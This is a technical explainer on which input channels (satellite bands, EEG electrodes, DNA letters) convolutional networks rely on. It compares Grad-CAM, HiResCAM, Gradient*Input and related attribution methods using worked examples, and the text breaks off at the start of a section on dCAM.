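# Finding which input channels a model relies on: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients compared

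## Multichannel inputs and the three questions asked of them

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's output for a given input by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For photographs, the parts are usually pixels, and the explanation is a heat map over the picture.

Many models in science and medicine take inputs that have several different kinds of measurement at each location. A satellite image may record near-infrared light as well as red, green and blue, and a brain scan can stack several MRI sequences of the same slice. A heat map shows which locations mattered, but not whether the model relied on near-infrared or on red. This can be what a user most needs to know, because one sensor may be noisy, or one MRI sequence may carry an artifact that happens to predict the diagnosis. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT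 and Integrated Gradients all apply to convolutional neural networks, which process an input by sliding small grids of weights across it, but they preserve very different amounts of information about the separate measurements.

### Three multichannel inputs

An input with C channels is a C × H × W block of numbers, where H is the height and W is the width. Each channel is a complete H × W picture, so each height-width position has C values, one per channel.

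Sentinel-2, a pair of European Space Agency Earth-observation satellites, records 13 spectral bands. *EuroSAT* (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017) contains 27,000 patches of 64 × 64 pixels cut from Sentinel-2 images, each labeled with one of ten land-cover classes. One input is therefore a 13 × 64 × 64 block, or 53,248 numbers. The bands run from 443 nanometers, at the violet end of visible light, to 2,190 nanometers, in the shortwave infrared. Red, green, blue and one near-infrared band have 10-meter pixels, while three bands meant for atmospheric correction have 60-meter pixels. Resampling those three to the common 10-meter grid spreads each measurement over 36 pixels, so fine detail in an attribution for one of these bands can't reflect detail in what the satellite measured.

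In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record voltage over time, and the electrodes are the channels. In *EEGNet*, Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2016) designed a small convolutional network for brain-computer interfaces and tested it on four data sets. In one, 22 electrodes recorded people imagining movements, and two seconds at 128 samples per second makes a 22 × 256 input. The EEGNet code reshapes this to 1 × 22 × 256, so the axis that the software labels "channels" has length one and the electrodes lie along the height. With such a model, it is worth checking which axis a library function sums when it sums "over channels".

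DNA is the odd case. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explained networks that classify strings over the letters A, C, G and T. The usual encoding, called one-hot, gives each letter its own row and puts a 1 in the row of the letter present and a 0 in the other three. The string GAT becomes:

| | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 |
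|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A satellite pixel has a value in every band, but here only one of the four channels is nonzero at each position. The input used for comparison determines whether an absent letter can receive any credit.

### Input channels and feature maps

Much of the literature also uses "channel" for a feature map, one of the K grids of numbers that a convolutional layer inside a network produces. For instance, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Grad-CAM as measuring "channel importance", meaning the importance of feature maps in the last convolutional layer. A reader with a 13-band model could easily mistake this for a ranking of bands. Below, an input channel is a layer of the input, written c, and a feature map is an output of a convolutional layer,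 written A^k.

The first convolution connects the two. Each feature map has its own filter, and the filter holds a small h × w grid of weights for every input channel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes the operation as a separate convolution of each input map, followed by an elementwise sum. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the algebra, which in the present notation reads:

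$$A^k_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(b^k + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{u=1}^{h}\sum_{v=1}^{w} F^k_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}\right)$$

Here x is the input, F^k is the filter, and b^k is a constant. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a filter one pixel wide has two input channels, with weight +1 on near-infrared and −1 on red. A leafy pixel with near-infrared and red values of 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.4, and so does a brighter pixel with values of 0.6 and 0.2. A water pixel with values of 0.02 and 0.05 gives −0.03, which the ReLU turns into 0. The resulting feature map responds to vegetation but belongs to neither band. The index c appears only on the right-hand side of the formula because the formula sums over channels. Every later layer combines the feature maps further, so a method has to go back through the weights to the input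 to recover what a given band contributed.

Most image networks merge their input channels in the first layer, but EEGNet doesn't combine the electrodes until its second convolution. Its first layer slides filters along time within each electrode, so the feature maps still have one row per electrode.

### Terms for assigning credit

The class score is the network's output for the class being explained, before the final softmax step converts all the scores into probabilities. People usually explain the score rather than the probability, since a class's probability can rise just because another class's score falls.

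A gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when one number changes slightly. If raising the red value at one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is about 2. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all input values in a single sweep from the score back through the layers. At each ReLU, it passes the gradient on if the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so once a score has leveled off, its gradient can be zero even for the band that raised it.

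An attribution is a number for how much a part of the input contributes to the model's output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it relative to a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of what one wants to explain. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with the case where the cause is missing. The baseline for a black-and-white digit might be an all-black image, but the choice is harder for a block of 13 bands. Attributions computed for every channel at every position form a position-channel map with the same C × H × W shape as the input.

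The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, it is a feature's average marginal effect on the output over all orders of adding the features. Suppose the class score is 0 with neither band, 2 with near-infrared alone, 1 with red alone and 5 with both. If near-infrared is added first, it adds 2 and red then adds 3. If red is added first, it adds 1 and near-infrared then adds 4. The Shapley value is therefore (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for near-infrared and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for red, and the two sum to 5. An exact calculation requires the score for every subset of features. This is feasible for 13 whole bands, which have 8,192 subsets, but not for the 53,248 separate values in a patch.

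### Local, model and task questions

"Which channels matter?" can mean at least three different questions, and much confusion in applied work comes from answering one and presenting the result as an answer to another.

- Which channel mattered at this place in this input? (the local question)
- Which channels does this trained model use overall? (the model question)
- Which channels does the task need? (the task question)

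In crop mapping, a farmer who disputes the label on one field is asking the local question. An engineer who needs to know whether the model will still work if a sensor is lost is asking the model question, and an agency deciding which bands the next satellite should carry is asking the task question. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes similarly between a customer refused credit, an engineer looking for bugs and a scientist ranking genes for laboratory work. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) classifies importance scores on two axes, local or global and model or data, and places gradient-based localization, the approach behind Grad-CAM, among local explanations of a model.

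A position-channel map addresses the local question directly. Getting from there to the model question takes aggregation: sum each input channel over positions to obtain its channel total, then combine the totals over many inputs. The step is simple and loses a lot. Imagine a map with only two positions:

| | field | lake | channel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| near-infrared | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| red | +1 | 0 | +1 |

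Near-infrared had the larger effect at both positions, but its effects sum to zero, so red ranks higher. Summing absolute values would reverse the order. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, make a related objection to global band rankings, which is that a band can be unimportant on average but decisive in a small region. An aggregate can still be a fair answer to the model question if the author states which inputs went into it and how they were combined.

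Importance scores for a model, however they are aggregated, do not establish which channels matter for the task. Harel and colleagues give an example with two identical features and two regression models. Lasso, whose penalty favors few nonzero weights, puts all the weight on one copy, while ridge regression, whose penalty favors small weights, splits it evenly. The models make the same predictions on the same data, but their importance scores differ. Harel and colleagues also prove that no score with the Shapley value's defining properties can guarantee that feature importance in a perfectly accurate model matches feature importance in its data, except when every set of features has value zero.

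Readers also can't tell from a method's name which question it answers. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to four features, leaving out body mass index, and computed Shapley values in two ways. When they treated missing features as independent of the known ones, body mass index received no credit, as expected for a feature the model doesn't use. When they let the known features predict the missing ones, it received some credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend both calculations. The first was better at finding changes that would lower a loan applicant's predicted risk, while the second recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. Both calculations are tractable for the linear models they used, but the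 choice between them arises for any model with correlated inputs.

The direct way to answer the task question is to retrain with fewer channels. Helber and colleagues did this on EuroSAT. A network given only red, green and blue reached 98.57% accuracy, compared with 98.30% for a color-infrared combination and 97.05% for a shortwave-infrared one. So classifying these ten classes at that accuracy doesn't require infrared, though a network trained on all 13 bands might still rely on it. The comparison somewhat favors visible light, since they started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

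Retraining results can also contradict an attribution ranking. In *Illusion of Explainability*, Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) ranked the ten Sentinel-2 bands used by a crop-mapping model, then trained new models on five bands at a time. Models trained on the five lowest-ranked bands did at least as well as those trained on the five highest. But when the ranking came from a second, equally accurate training run, models retrained on the top five bands did better than those retrained on the bottom five. Tahiliani and colleagues suggest that redundancy between the bands explains these results.

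"Need" is also ambiguous when channels carry overlapping information. Catav and colleagues argue that a scientist should treat two highly correlated genes as equally important, since they carry the same information about the disease. But a predictor can do without either gene if it has the other. Strictly, need is a property of sets of channels, so a list with one number per channel can't express it.

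### What the four methods return

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced two of the methods. Grad-CAM uses gradients of the class score to weight the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last, and adds them into one coarse heat map. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges that heat map to the input's size and multiplies it, point by point, by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that also discards negative gradients at every ReLU. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017) sends differences from a baseline back through the network to assign each input value a share of the change in the output. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017) accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

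For a EuroSAT patch, Grad-CAM's enlarged map has 4,096 values, one per pixel, and doesn't distinguish between bands. Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients each produce 53,248 values, one for every pixel in each of the 13 bands. Having separate values for each band doesn't guarantee that they are correct, but the local question about channels can't be answered without them.

A published figure with one value per pixel is poor evidence that the method behind it produced no channel values, because these may have been combined for display. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes plain gradient maps as keeping only the maximum across channels at each point when the image has more than one channel. Taking the maximum or the sum across channels turns any position-channel map into a picture that resembles a Grad-CAM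 heat map, but the original array may still hold the separate channel values.

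## Where Grad-CAM loses the input channels

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps inside a network rather than from the input. Most image networks have already added their input channels together by that point, so the heat map can't separate one band from another. Grad-CAM then discards more information by averaging gradients over positions and summing the feature maps. In most networks the input channels are lost before these two steps, though descriptions of the method often suggest that the steps remove them.

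### How Grad-CAM builds its map

The user chooses a class and a convolutional layer and runs the network on one input. The layer produces K feature maps, each a grid with Z positions. Backpropagation runs from the class score y to this layer and stops there, which gives a gradient for every value in every feature map.

Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradients over all positions in a feature map to get a single weight for that map:

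$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and apply a ReLU:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The original paper also labels these symbols with c for the class. Here c always means an input channel, so the formulas leave out the class.

The map L is as coarse as the layer it comes from. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, so 196 values cover a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the points between grid values with weighted averages of their neighbors, enlarges the map to the input size.

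The ReLU sets the map to zero wherever the weighted sum is negative, so a region that lowered the class score looks the same as one that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the negative positions to belong to other classes. They also reverse the signs of the gradients to make a second map, which highlights regions that count against the chosen class.

Grad-CAM generalizes an earlier method called Class Activation Mapping (CAM). CAM works only for networks that average each feature map over its positions and then combine the averages in a single layer of weights:

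$$y = \sum_{k} w_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A^k_{ij}$$

CAM takes the weights w_k from the network and draws the sum of w_k A^k_ij over k at each position. In the networks CAM works on, the gradient of y with respect to A^k_ij is w_k/Z at every position, so the average gradient is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore CAM's map divided by Z, and rescaling the map for display removes that constant. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it also works on networks with other final layers, without retraining.

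### What "channel averaging" gets wrong

Grad-CAM averages over positions, i and j, and sums over feature maps, k. The input channel index, c, doesn't appear in either formula, so the common explanation that Grad-CAM loses the channels by averaging over them is wrong.

The confusion arises because feature maps are also called channels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes averaging each channel's gradients over its spatial dimensions and then taking a weighted sum of the channels. The documentation of Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, likewise describes an average "for each output channel" and a sum over all channels. Both descriptions are correct if "channels" means feature maps. Ma and colleagues, whose own channels are spectral bands, write that Grad-CAM and similar methods "aggregate over channels and produce a single heatmap". This wrongly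 suggests that Grad-CAM has a value for each band before it combines them.

A plain gradient map has separate values for each band, so the bands can be recovered even when the displayed picture combines them. Skipping the sum in Grad-CAM doesn't recover them, because it leaves one map per feature map. If the last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, a 13-band input gives 512 maps, none of which corresponds to a band.

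### Two models with the same map

Suppose an input has two channels. At one pixel, channel 1 is 4 and channel 2 is 2, and both are 0 everywhere else. Models P and Q each have a single convolution filter, one pixel wide, that produces one feature map, h. P's filter gives the two channels weights of 1 and 0, so h = x₁. Q's filter gives them weights of 0 and 2, so h = 2·x₂. Each model sums h over all pixels to get its class score.

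Both feature maps are 4 at the chosen pixel and 0 elsewhere, so both class scores are 4. Since the score is the sum of h over all pixels, its gradient with respect to h is 1 at every pixel, and the average gradient is also 1. Grad-CAM multiplies h by this average and returns it unchanged.

| | model P | model Q |
|---|---|---|
| feature map at the pixel | 4 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM weight | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM map at the pixel | 4 | 4 |
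| class score if channel 1 is set to 0 | 0 | 4 |
| class score if channel 2 is set to 0 | 4 | 0 |

The two heat maps are identical at every pixel, although P uses only channel 1 and Q uses only channel 2. If the first sensor failed, P would lose the only channel it uses and Q would be unaffected, but an engineer could not tell this from the heat maps.

P and Q are two of many such models, because any filter whose weights a and b satisfy 4a + 2b = 4 produces the same map on this input. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, each channel contributes 2. With a = 2 and b = −2, channel 1 contributes 8 and channel 2 subtracts 4, so the map also doesn't show when a channel counts against the class.

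Choosing an earlier layer doesn't help, because h is already the output of the first convolution. In deeper networks, it also makes the map worse at locating objects, as Selvaraju and colleagues found when they tried Grad-CAM at several layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, another image classifier.

Let g be the part of the network up to and including the chosen layer, and f the part after it, so that y = f(g(x)). Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, split a network this way to write out Grad-CAM's two formulas. Both use only the feature maps, A = g(x), and the gradient of f at A. So any two networks that have the same f and produce the same A from an input must have identical Grad-CAM maps for that input, however differently their first parts use the input channels. Enlarging the map can't change this, because interpolation uses only the values already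 in the map.

The result applies to one input at a time. If channel 1 is 0 at the pixel and channel 2 is still 2, P's map is blank and Q's is not. Someone could therefore learn about the channels by altering them and recomputing the map, but the information would come from the alteration, and it would be simpler to measure the change in score. Methods that carry the calculation all the way back to the input can separate P from Q without altering individual channels by hand. With a zero baseline, for instance, Integrated Gradients assigns all 4 units of credit to channel 1 in P and all 4 to channel 2 in Q.

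The problem is easier to notice with time series than with images. A recording from several sensors has one series per sensor, but CAM returns only one series of importance values over time. *dCAM* (2022) describes this as enough for classifying a series with one variable but not one with several. With images, a viewer can guess the channel from prior knowledge, so the missing information is less obvious. A bright patch over a forest may look like evidence that the model used near-infrared light, which vegetation reflects strongly, but a model that used only green light could produce the same patch.

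### Summing the feature maps

If a network keeps its input channels separate, Grad-CAM loses the distinction between them when it sums over feature maps. Suppose a third model has two feature maps, A¹ = x₁ and A² = x₂, and adds up both over all pixels. On the same input, both weights are 1. The weighted feature maps are 4 and 2 at the pixel, which shows how much each channel contributes, but Grad-CAM adds them and gives 6. Some researchers build networks that keep their channels separate so that they can stop before this addition.

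Most networks mix the input channels at the start, so the separate terms α_k A^k describe only feature maps. Summing them still loses information. If one feature map contributes +5 at some position and another contributes −5, the heat map is blank there, as if neither had responded. One map might depend mostly on red and the other mostly on near-infrared, but finding that out requires going back through g.

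### Averaging the gradients over positions

Averaging the gradients over positions causes a different kind of error, which affects the locations that the map highlights. For example, a layer might have a single feature map with two positions, whose activations (values) are 3 and 1 and whose gradients are +1 and −1. If the rest of the network is linear and adds no constant, the class score is 3 − 1 = 2. The gradients average to 0, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of 0 and returns an empty map, even though the first position raised the score by 3 and the second lowered it by 1.

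Averaging the gradients can also highlight a position that the model doesn't use. If two positions have activations of 2 and 5 and gradients of 1 and 0, the weight is 0.5 and the map is 1 and 2.5, so the second position is brightest even though it has no effect on the score.

These positions could also be input channels, as in EEGNet, whose first layer keeps a separate row for each electrode. A Grad-CAM map at that layer has separate values for each electrode, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients over both electrodes and time to get each feature map's weight. If the next layer doesn't use electrode 2, the map can still highlight it because all the electrodes in a feature map share the same weight.

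*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces the problem to Grad-CAM's use of one weight per feature map. A single weight can scale the map or reverse all its signs, but it can't scale some positions differently from others. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) similarly criticizes CAM methods in general for summarizing gradients over space, so that a gradient's position has no direct influence on a feature map's weight.

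HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, leaves out the average. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, and then sums over feature maps:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example with an empty Grad-CAM map, this gives 3 and −1, which add up to the score of 2. In the other example, it gives 2 and 0. Users normally apply a ReLU before displaying the map, so the −1 would appear blank.

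Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested how much the average matters in a trained network. They modified VGG-16 so that the first fully connected layer after the convolutions permanently ignored the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last set of feature maps. Working backward through the convolutions, they found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network's top five predictions still included the right class for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version.

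They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same class at the bottom. Half of the images joined two photographs, and an image generator produced the other half. For each heat map, they divided the magnitude of the bottom strip by the magnitude of the whole map (both measured as the square root of the sum of squares) and multiplied by 100. The correct value was 0, but Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated images. Six other CAM methods averaged between 18.5 and 55.8. Only HiResCAM scored 0, because the gradient is zero wherever the network has no connection.

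This network is artificial, and ordinary networks rarely have a region cut off so completely. But the right answer is known here, unlike in most tests of heat maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that for a small untrained network with the same kind of blind spot and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the corresponding patch of the image isn't entirely black.

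HiResCAM also made an error in this experiment. Its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% had no influence on the score. Each position in the last layer depends on a wide patch of pixels, and enlarging the grid assigns its value to a much smaller area. Some pixels in the blank area could therefore still change the score through the grid rows above it. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) states the assumption behind enlarging the map, that the influential regions of a feature map are also the influential regions of the input. This is a reasonable approximation for finding a large object, but a blank area in an enlarged map doesn't prove that the model ignored those pixels.

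### What HiResCAM proves, and for which networks

Draelos and Carin's guarantee covers networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The class score of such a network is a weighted sum of all the values in its last feature maps, plus a constant:

$$y = b + \sum_{k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient with respect to A^k_ij is w^k_ij, so HiResCAM's value at a position in the last layer is the exact sum of the terms that position contributes to the score, rather than an estimate of its importance. The values over all positions add up to y − b.

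What a user gains depends on how the network ends:

| end of the network | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | HiResCAM at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| averaging over positions, then one fully connected layer | same map as CAM | same map as CAM |
| one fully connected layer, without averaging | can highlight unused locations | exact contribution of each location |
| several fully connected layers | no guarantee | no guarantee |

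ResNets and DenseNets, two common families of image classifiers, normally end with an average over positions. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result at the last convolutional layer of these networks, because the gradients within each feature map are equal. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the general guarantee doesn't cover it. HiResCAM scored perfectly on the masked VGG-16 because the gradient had to be zero at the severed connections.

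To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet and a DenseNet to remove the averaging. On a standard set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the model used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, but this follows from the proof that its map is identical to the standard they measured it against. Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans where Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

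HiResCAM doesn't recover the input channels either. It uses the same feature maps and gradient of f as Grad-CAM, so it also returns 4 at the pixel for both P and Q. Its guarantee covers which locations the model used, but not which bands.

Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM applied to the input is the same as Gradient * Input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. These products distinguish the two models. For P they are 4 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, and for Q they are 0 and 4. This works only if we leave out the sum over k, which at the input becomes a sum over the channels. However, Draelos and Carin consider maps computed at the input too noisy to distinguish between classes in practice, which is one reason for working at a late layer.

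### A method designed to locate objects

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to show where in a photograph a network had detected an object, such as a cat or a dog, which helps explain why it doesn't distinguish between input channels. They chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between recognizing objects and keeping track of their positions. Photographs have only three color channels, so few users would have asked which one the network relied on.

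The Grad-CAM paper's main numerical test was object localization on ImageNet. The paper kept the parts of each heat map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared it with the labeled box. For the top predicted class, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error of 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for a method based on plain gradients and 57.20% for CAM. CAM did slightly better when the test allowed five predictions, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM, but it needed a modified network that classified images less accurately.

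Localization also supported using the ReLU. In a simplified version of the test, removing it raised the top-prediction error from 59.65% to 74.98%, so discarding negative values helped with drawing boxes around objects. Replacing the average of the gradients with their maximum barely changed the error, which was 59.96%.

A good bounding box is still weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that recognizes trains by the tracks. An accurate heat map would highlight the tracks and score badly against the outline of the train. In their experiments, Grad-CAM overlapped with the labeled objects slightly more than HiResCAM did (31.8% against 29.1% on the altered ResNet), even though only HiResCAM matched the model's calculation. They suspect that Grad-CAM overlaps more because it spreads its highlights beyond the locations the model used.

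Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly. They masked patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how the class score changed and compared the changes with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean the same ordering of patches. But masking a patch removes all its colors together, so a heat map can score perfectly on this kind of test without showing which channels the model relies on. In the same test on P and Q, masking the important pixel would reduce both scores from 4 to 0, and both maps would pass.

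### One heat map over several sensors

Researchers sometimes present a Grad-CAM map as though it showed which input channels a model relies on. In *A cross-domain framework for emotion and stress detection*, Almadhor, Ojo and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to detect stress from wearable sensors, then adapted it to recognize activities such as running and walking. The sensors recorded signals such as heart activity, muscle activity and breathing. Under the heading "Grad-CAM with multiple channels", they describe computing a map at the last convolutional layer, aligning it with the time axis and laying it over the traces from all the sensors.

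They write that the overlay shows "both temporal and sensor-specific relevance" and reveals which kinds of signal carried the most predictive information. It can't show which signals mattered most, because an aggregated map has only one value per time step. Drawing the map across several traces gives every sensor the same value at the same moment, so any apparent difference between sensors comes from the shapes of the traces underneath.

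The map was also nearly flat. Almadhor and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the explanation is uninformative. They suggest that features learned from stress data didn't suit activity recognition, and that the model relied on broad patterns rather than on particular sensors or moments. The claim about sensors doesn't follow from a flat map. Suppose the model used only skin temperature, which hardly changes in a five-second window. Its feature maps, and therefore its Grad-CAM map, would be nearly constant over time, even though the model depended entirely on one sensor.

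HiResCAM would probably not have helped. The network averages each feature map over time before its fully connected layers, so the nonzero gradients within a feature map are all equal, and averaging them can't make positive and negative values cancel. A flat curve more likely means that the weighted feature maps varied little, or that their sum was negative throughout and a ReLU removed it. The curve also comes from a single test sample, and the model's 82% accuracy is lower than the 87% it would have scored by always answering "running".

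The layout of the data also affects how to read a Grad-CAM map. Almadhor and colleagues describe the stress data as rows of 62 columns, which they reshaped into a sequence of "timesteps" with one channel. With that input, each position in the heat map corresponds to a column of the table, not a moment in time. The map could differ between columns for the same reason that a map from EEGNet's first layer can differ between electrodes. Plotting it over sensor traces on a shared time axis would put the values in the wrong places.

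## Getting channel information from class-activation maps

Grad-CAM users can try to add the missing channel information without switching methods. The quickest options use the existing trained network. One applies Grad-CAM's formula to the input itself, and another removes one channel at a time and combines the results with the heat map. The alternative is to train a new network that keeps the input channels separate.

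### Applying Grad-CAM at the input

Grad-CAM's formula can be applied to the input by treating the C input channels as if they were feature maps. Each channel's weight is then its average gradient over all positions, and leaving out the final sum gives one map per channel:

$$M_{c,ij} = x_{c,ij}\;\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i'}\sum_{j'}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{c,i'j'}}$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass, and it distinguishes models P and Q from the previous section.

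But each of these maps is just the channel's own picture multiplied by one number. The values in the red map are always largest where the red band itself is largest, whatever the model does there. Take the earlier field-and-lake example, and suppose that the model is linear and every input value is 1:

| | field | lake |
|---|---|---|
| near-infrared, true contribution | +3 | −3 |
| near-infrared, Grad-CAM at the input | 0 | 0 |
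| red, true contribution | +1 | 0 |
| red, Grad-CAM at the input | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Near-infrared disappears because its gradients cancel, and red gets credit at the lake, where the model ignores it.

Convolutional networks are especially prone to this cancellation because many of their filters detect edges. For example, if a channel has the pixel values 2, 2, 6, 6 and a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, the outputs after a ReLU are 0, 4 and 0, which sum to a class score of 4. The gradient is −1 at the second pixel, +1 at the third and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0 and the map is blank. The same happens with any filter whose weights sum to zero, apart from effects at the image border, even if the model depends entirely on that channel.

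If we don't average the gradients, the formula becomes Gradient * Input, which takes the same amount of compute and gives the true contributions in the field-and-lake example. For the edge, it gives −2 and +6, which add up to the score. Its maps are noisy, but averaging the gradients removes real information as well as noise.

### Blanking channels and multiplying by the heat map

Another option is to replace one channel with a fixed value, such as its mean, at every position and record how far the class score drops. For a 13-band input this takes 14 forward passes, including one on the original. Multiplying the list of drops, q(c), by a spatial heat map, s(g), gives a value for every channel at every position g:

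$$A(g,c) = s(g)\,q(c)$$

This is a rank-1 map. Every channel has the same spatial pattern, and every position has the same mix of channels.

Suppose channel 1 contributes 4 in region A, channel 2 contributes 4 in region B, and nothing else contributes. The class score is 8. Blanking either channel lowers it by 4, and an accurate heat map gives 4 to each region. The product is 16 in all four cells, or 2 after rescaling so that the cells add up to the score:

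| | true, region A | true, region B | rank-1, region A | rank-1, region B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| channel 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both factors are correct, but the rank-1 map puts half of the credit in the wrong cells. It would be exactly the same if the channels swapped regions.

A better heat map or list of weights can't fix this. To give channel 2 no credit in region A, either s(A) or q(2) must be zero. Setting s(A) to zero erases channel 1's real contribution in region A, and setting q(2) to zero erases channel 2's real contribution in region B. On an 8 × 8 grid with 13 bands, a full map has 832 independent values, while a rank-1 map has 76. Ma and colleagues tested a rank-1 map on three data sets, and it did worse in deletion tests than their position-channel method.

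The drops can also be misleading on their own. In the field-and-lake example, blanking near-infrared everywhere leaves the score unchanged, so the near-infrared map would be entirely blank. If two channels are redundant and the model needs only one of them, blanking either one alone has no effect. If the model multiplies two channels together, blanking either one removes the whole product, so the product is counted twice across the two drops.

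A large drop in accuracy when a channel is removed may also reflect a model's inability to handle missing channels. In *Channel Vision Transformers*, Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos (2023) trained a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, to identify which of 160 genetic changes had been made to cells in eight-channel microscope images. Accuracy was 52.06% with all eight channels, but averaged 5.91% across the eight tests that each left one out. The eight losses add up to about 369 percentage points, seven times the original accuracy, so they can't be each channel's share of the performance.

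When Bao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on random subsets of channels, leaving one out reduced accuracy only from 56.87% to 49.35%. The first network needed all eight channels to function, which matters to an engineer worried about sensor failure, but its drops in accuracy are a poor measure of how much evidence each channel supplied.

### Architectures that keep channels apart

If each feature map depends on only one input channel, Grad-CAM can add up each channel's maps separately and return one heat map per channel. A network can keep the channels separate by using a branch for each one or by using grouped convolutions, which divide the channels into groups and give each group its own filters. With one input channel per group, the channels stay separate until a later layer combines the groups.

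Changing the architecture means training a new model, whose maps don't explain the old one. Some networks, such as EEGNet, already keep their channels separate in the first layer and need no change.

*XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents a network for time series with two parallel branches. In the first branch, filters slide along time within each channel and produce feature maps with a row for every channel. In the second, filters span all the channels and produce maps with only a time axis. The network then joins the branches, applies another convolution, averages over time and classifies the result. Grad-CAM on the first branch gives a value for each channel and time step. Padding keeps the feature maps the same length as the input, so they don't need enlarging.

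Keeping the channels apart did not make XCM less accurate. It had the best average rank among the classifiers that Fauvel and colleagues compared on 30 public data sets, though its lead over the next two was not statistically significant.

Fauvel and colleagues tested XCM's explanations on artificial series with two channels. Channel 1 contained a square wave between time steps 60 and 80 in one class, while channel 2 was the same sine wave in every series. XCM classified all ten test series correctly, and its map highlighted steps 63 to 76 of channel 1. The map also had periodic high values on channel 2, which could not help distinguish the classes. Fauvel and colleagues consider this harmless because the pattern on channel 2 is uniform, but a user with real data wouldn't know in advance that the channel was uninformative.

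One likely cause is that all the channels in a feature map share one Grad-CAM weight, as the electrodes do in EEGNet. Averaging over time separately for each channel, or using HiResCAM, would avoid this.

XCM's channel map covers only the first branch, so it can also miss contributions. A channel that the model uses only in combination with others, through the second branch, may not show up in the map.

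### dCAM's permutations

The simplest way to keep channels separate is to slide every filter along one channel at a time throughout the network. The last layer still has one row per channel, so CAM returns a separate curve for each. But such a network can't detect patterns that involve several channels. In *dCAM*, Boniol and colleagues propose a network that combines channels and a procedure for separating their importance afterward:

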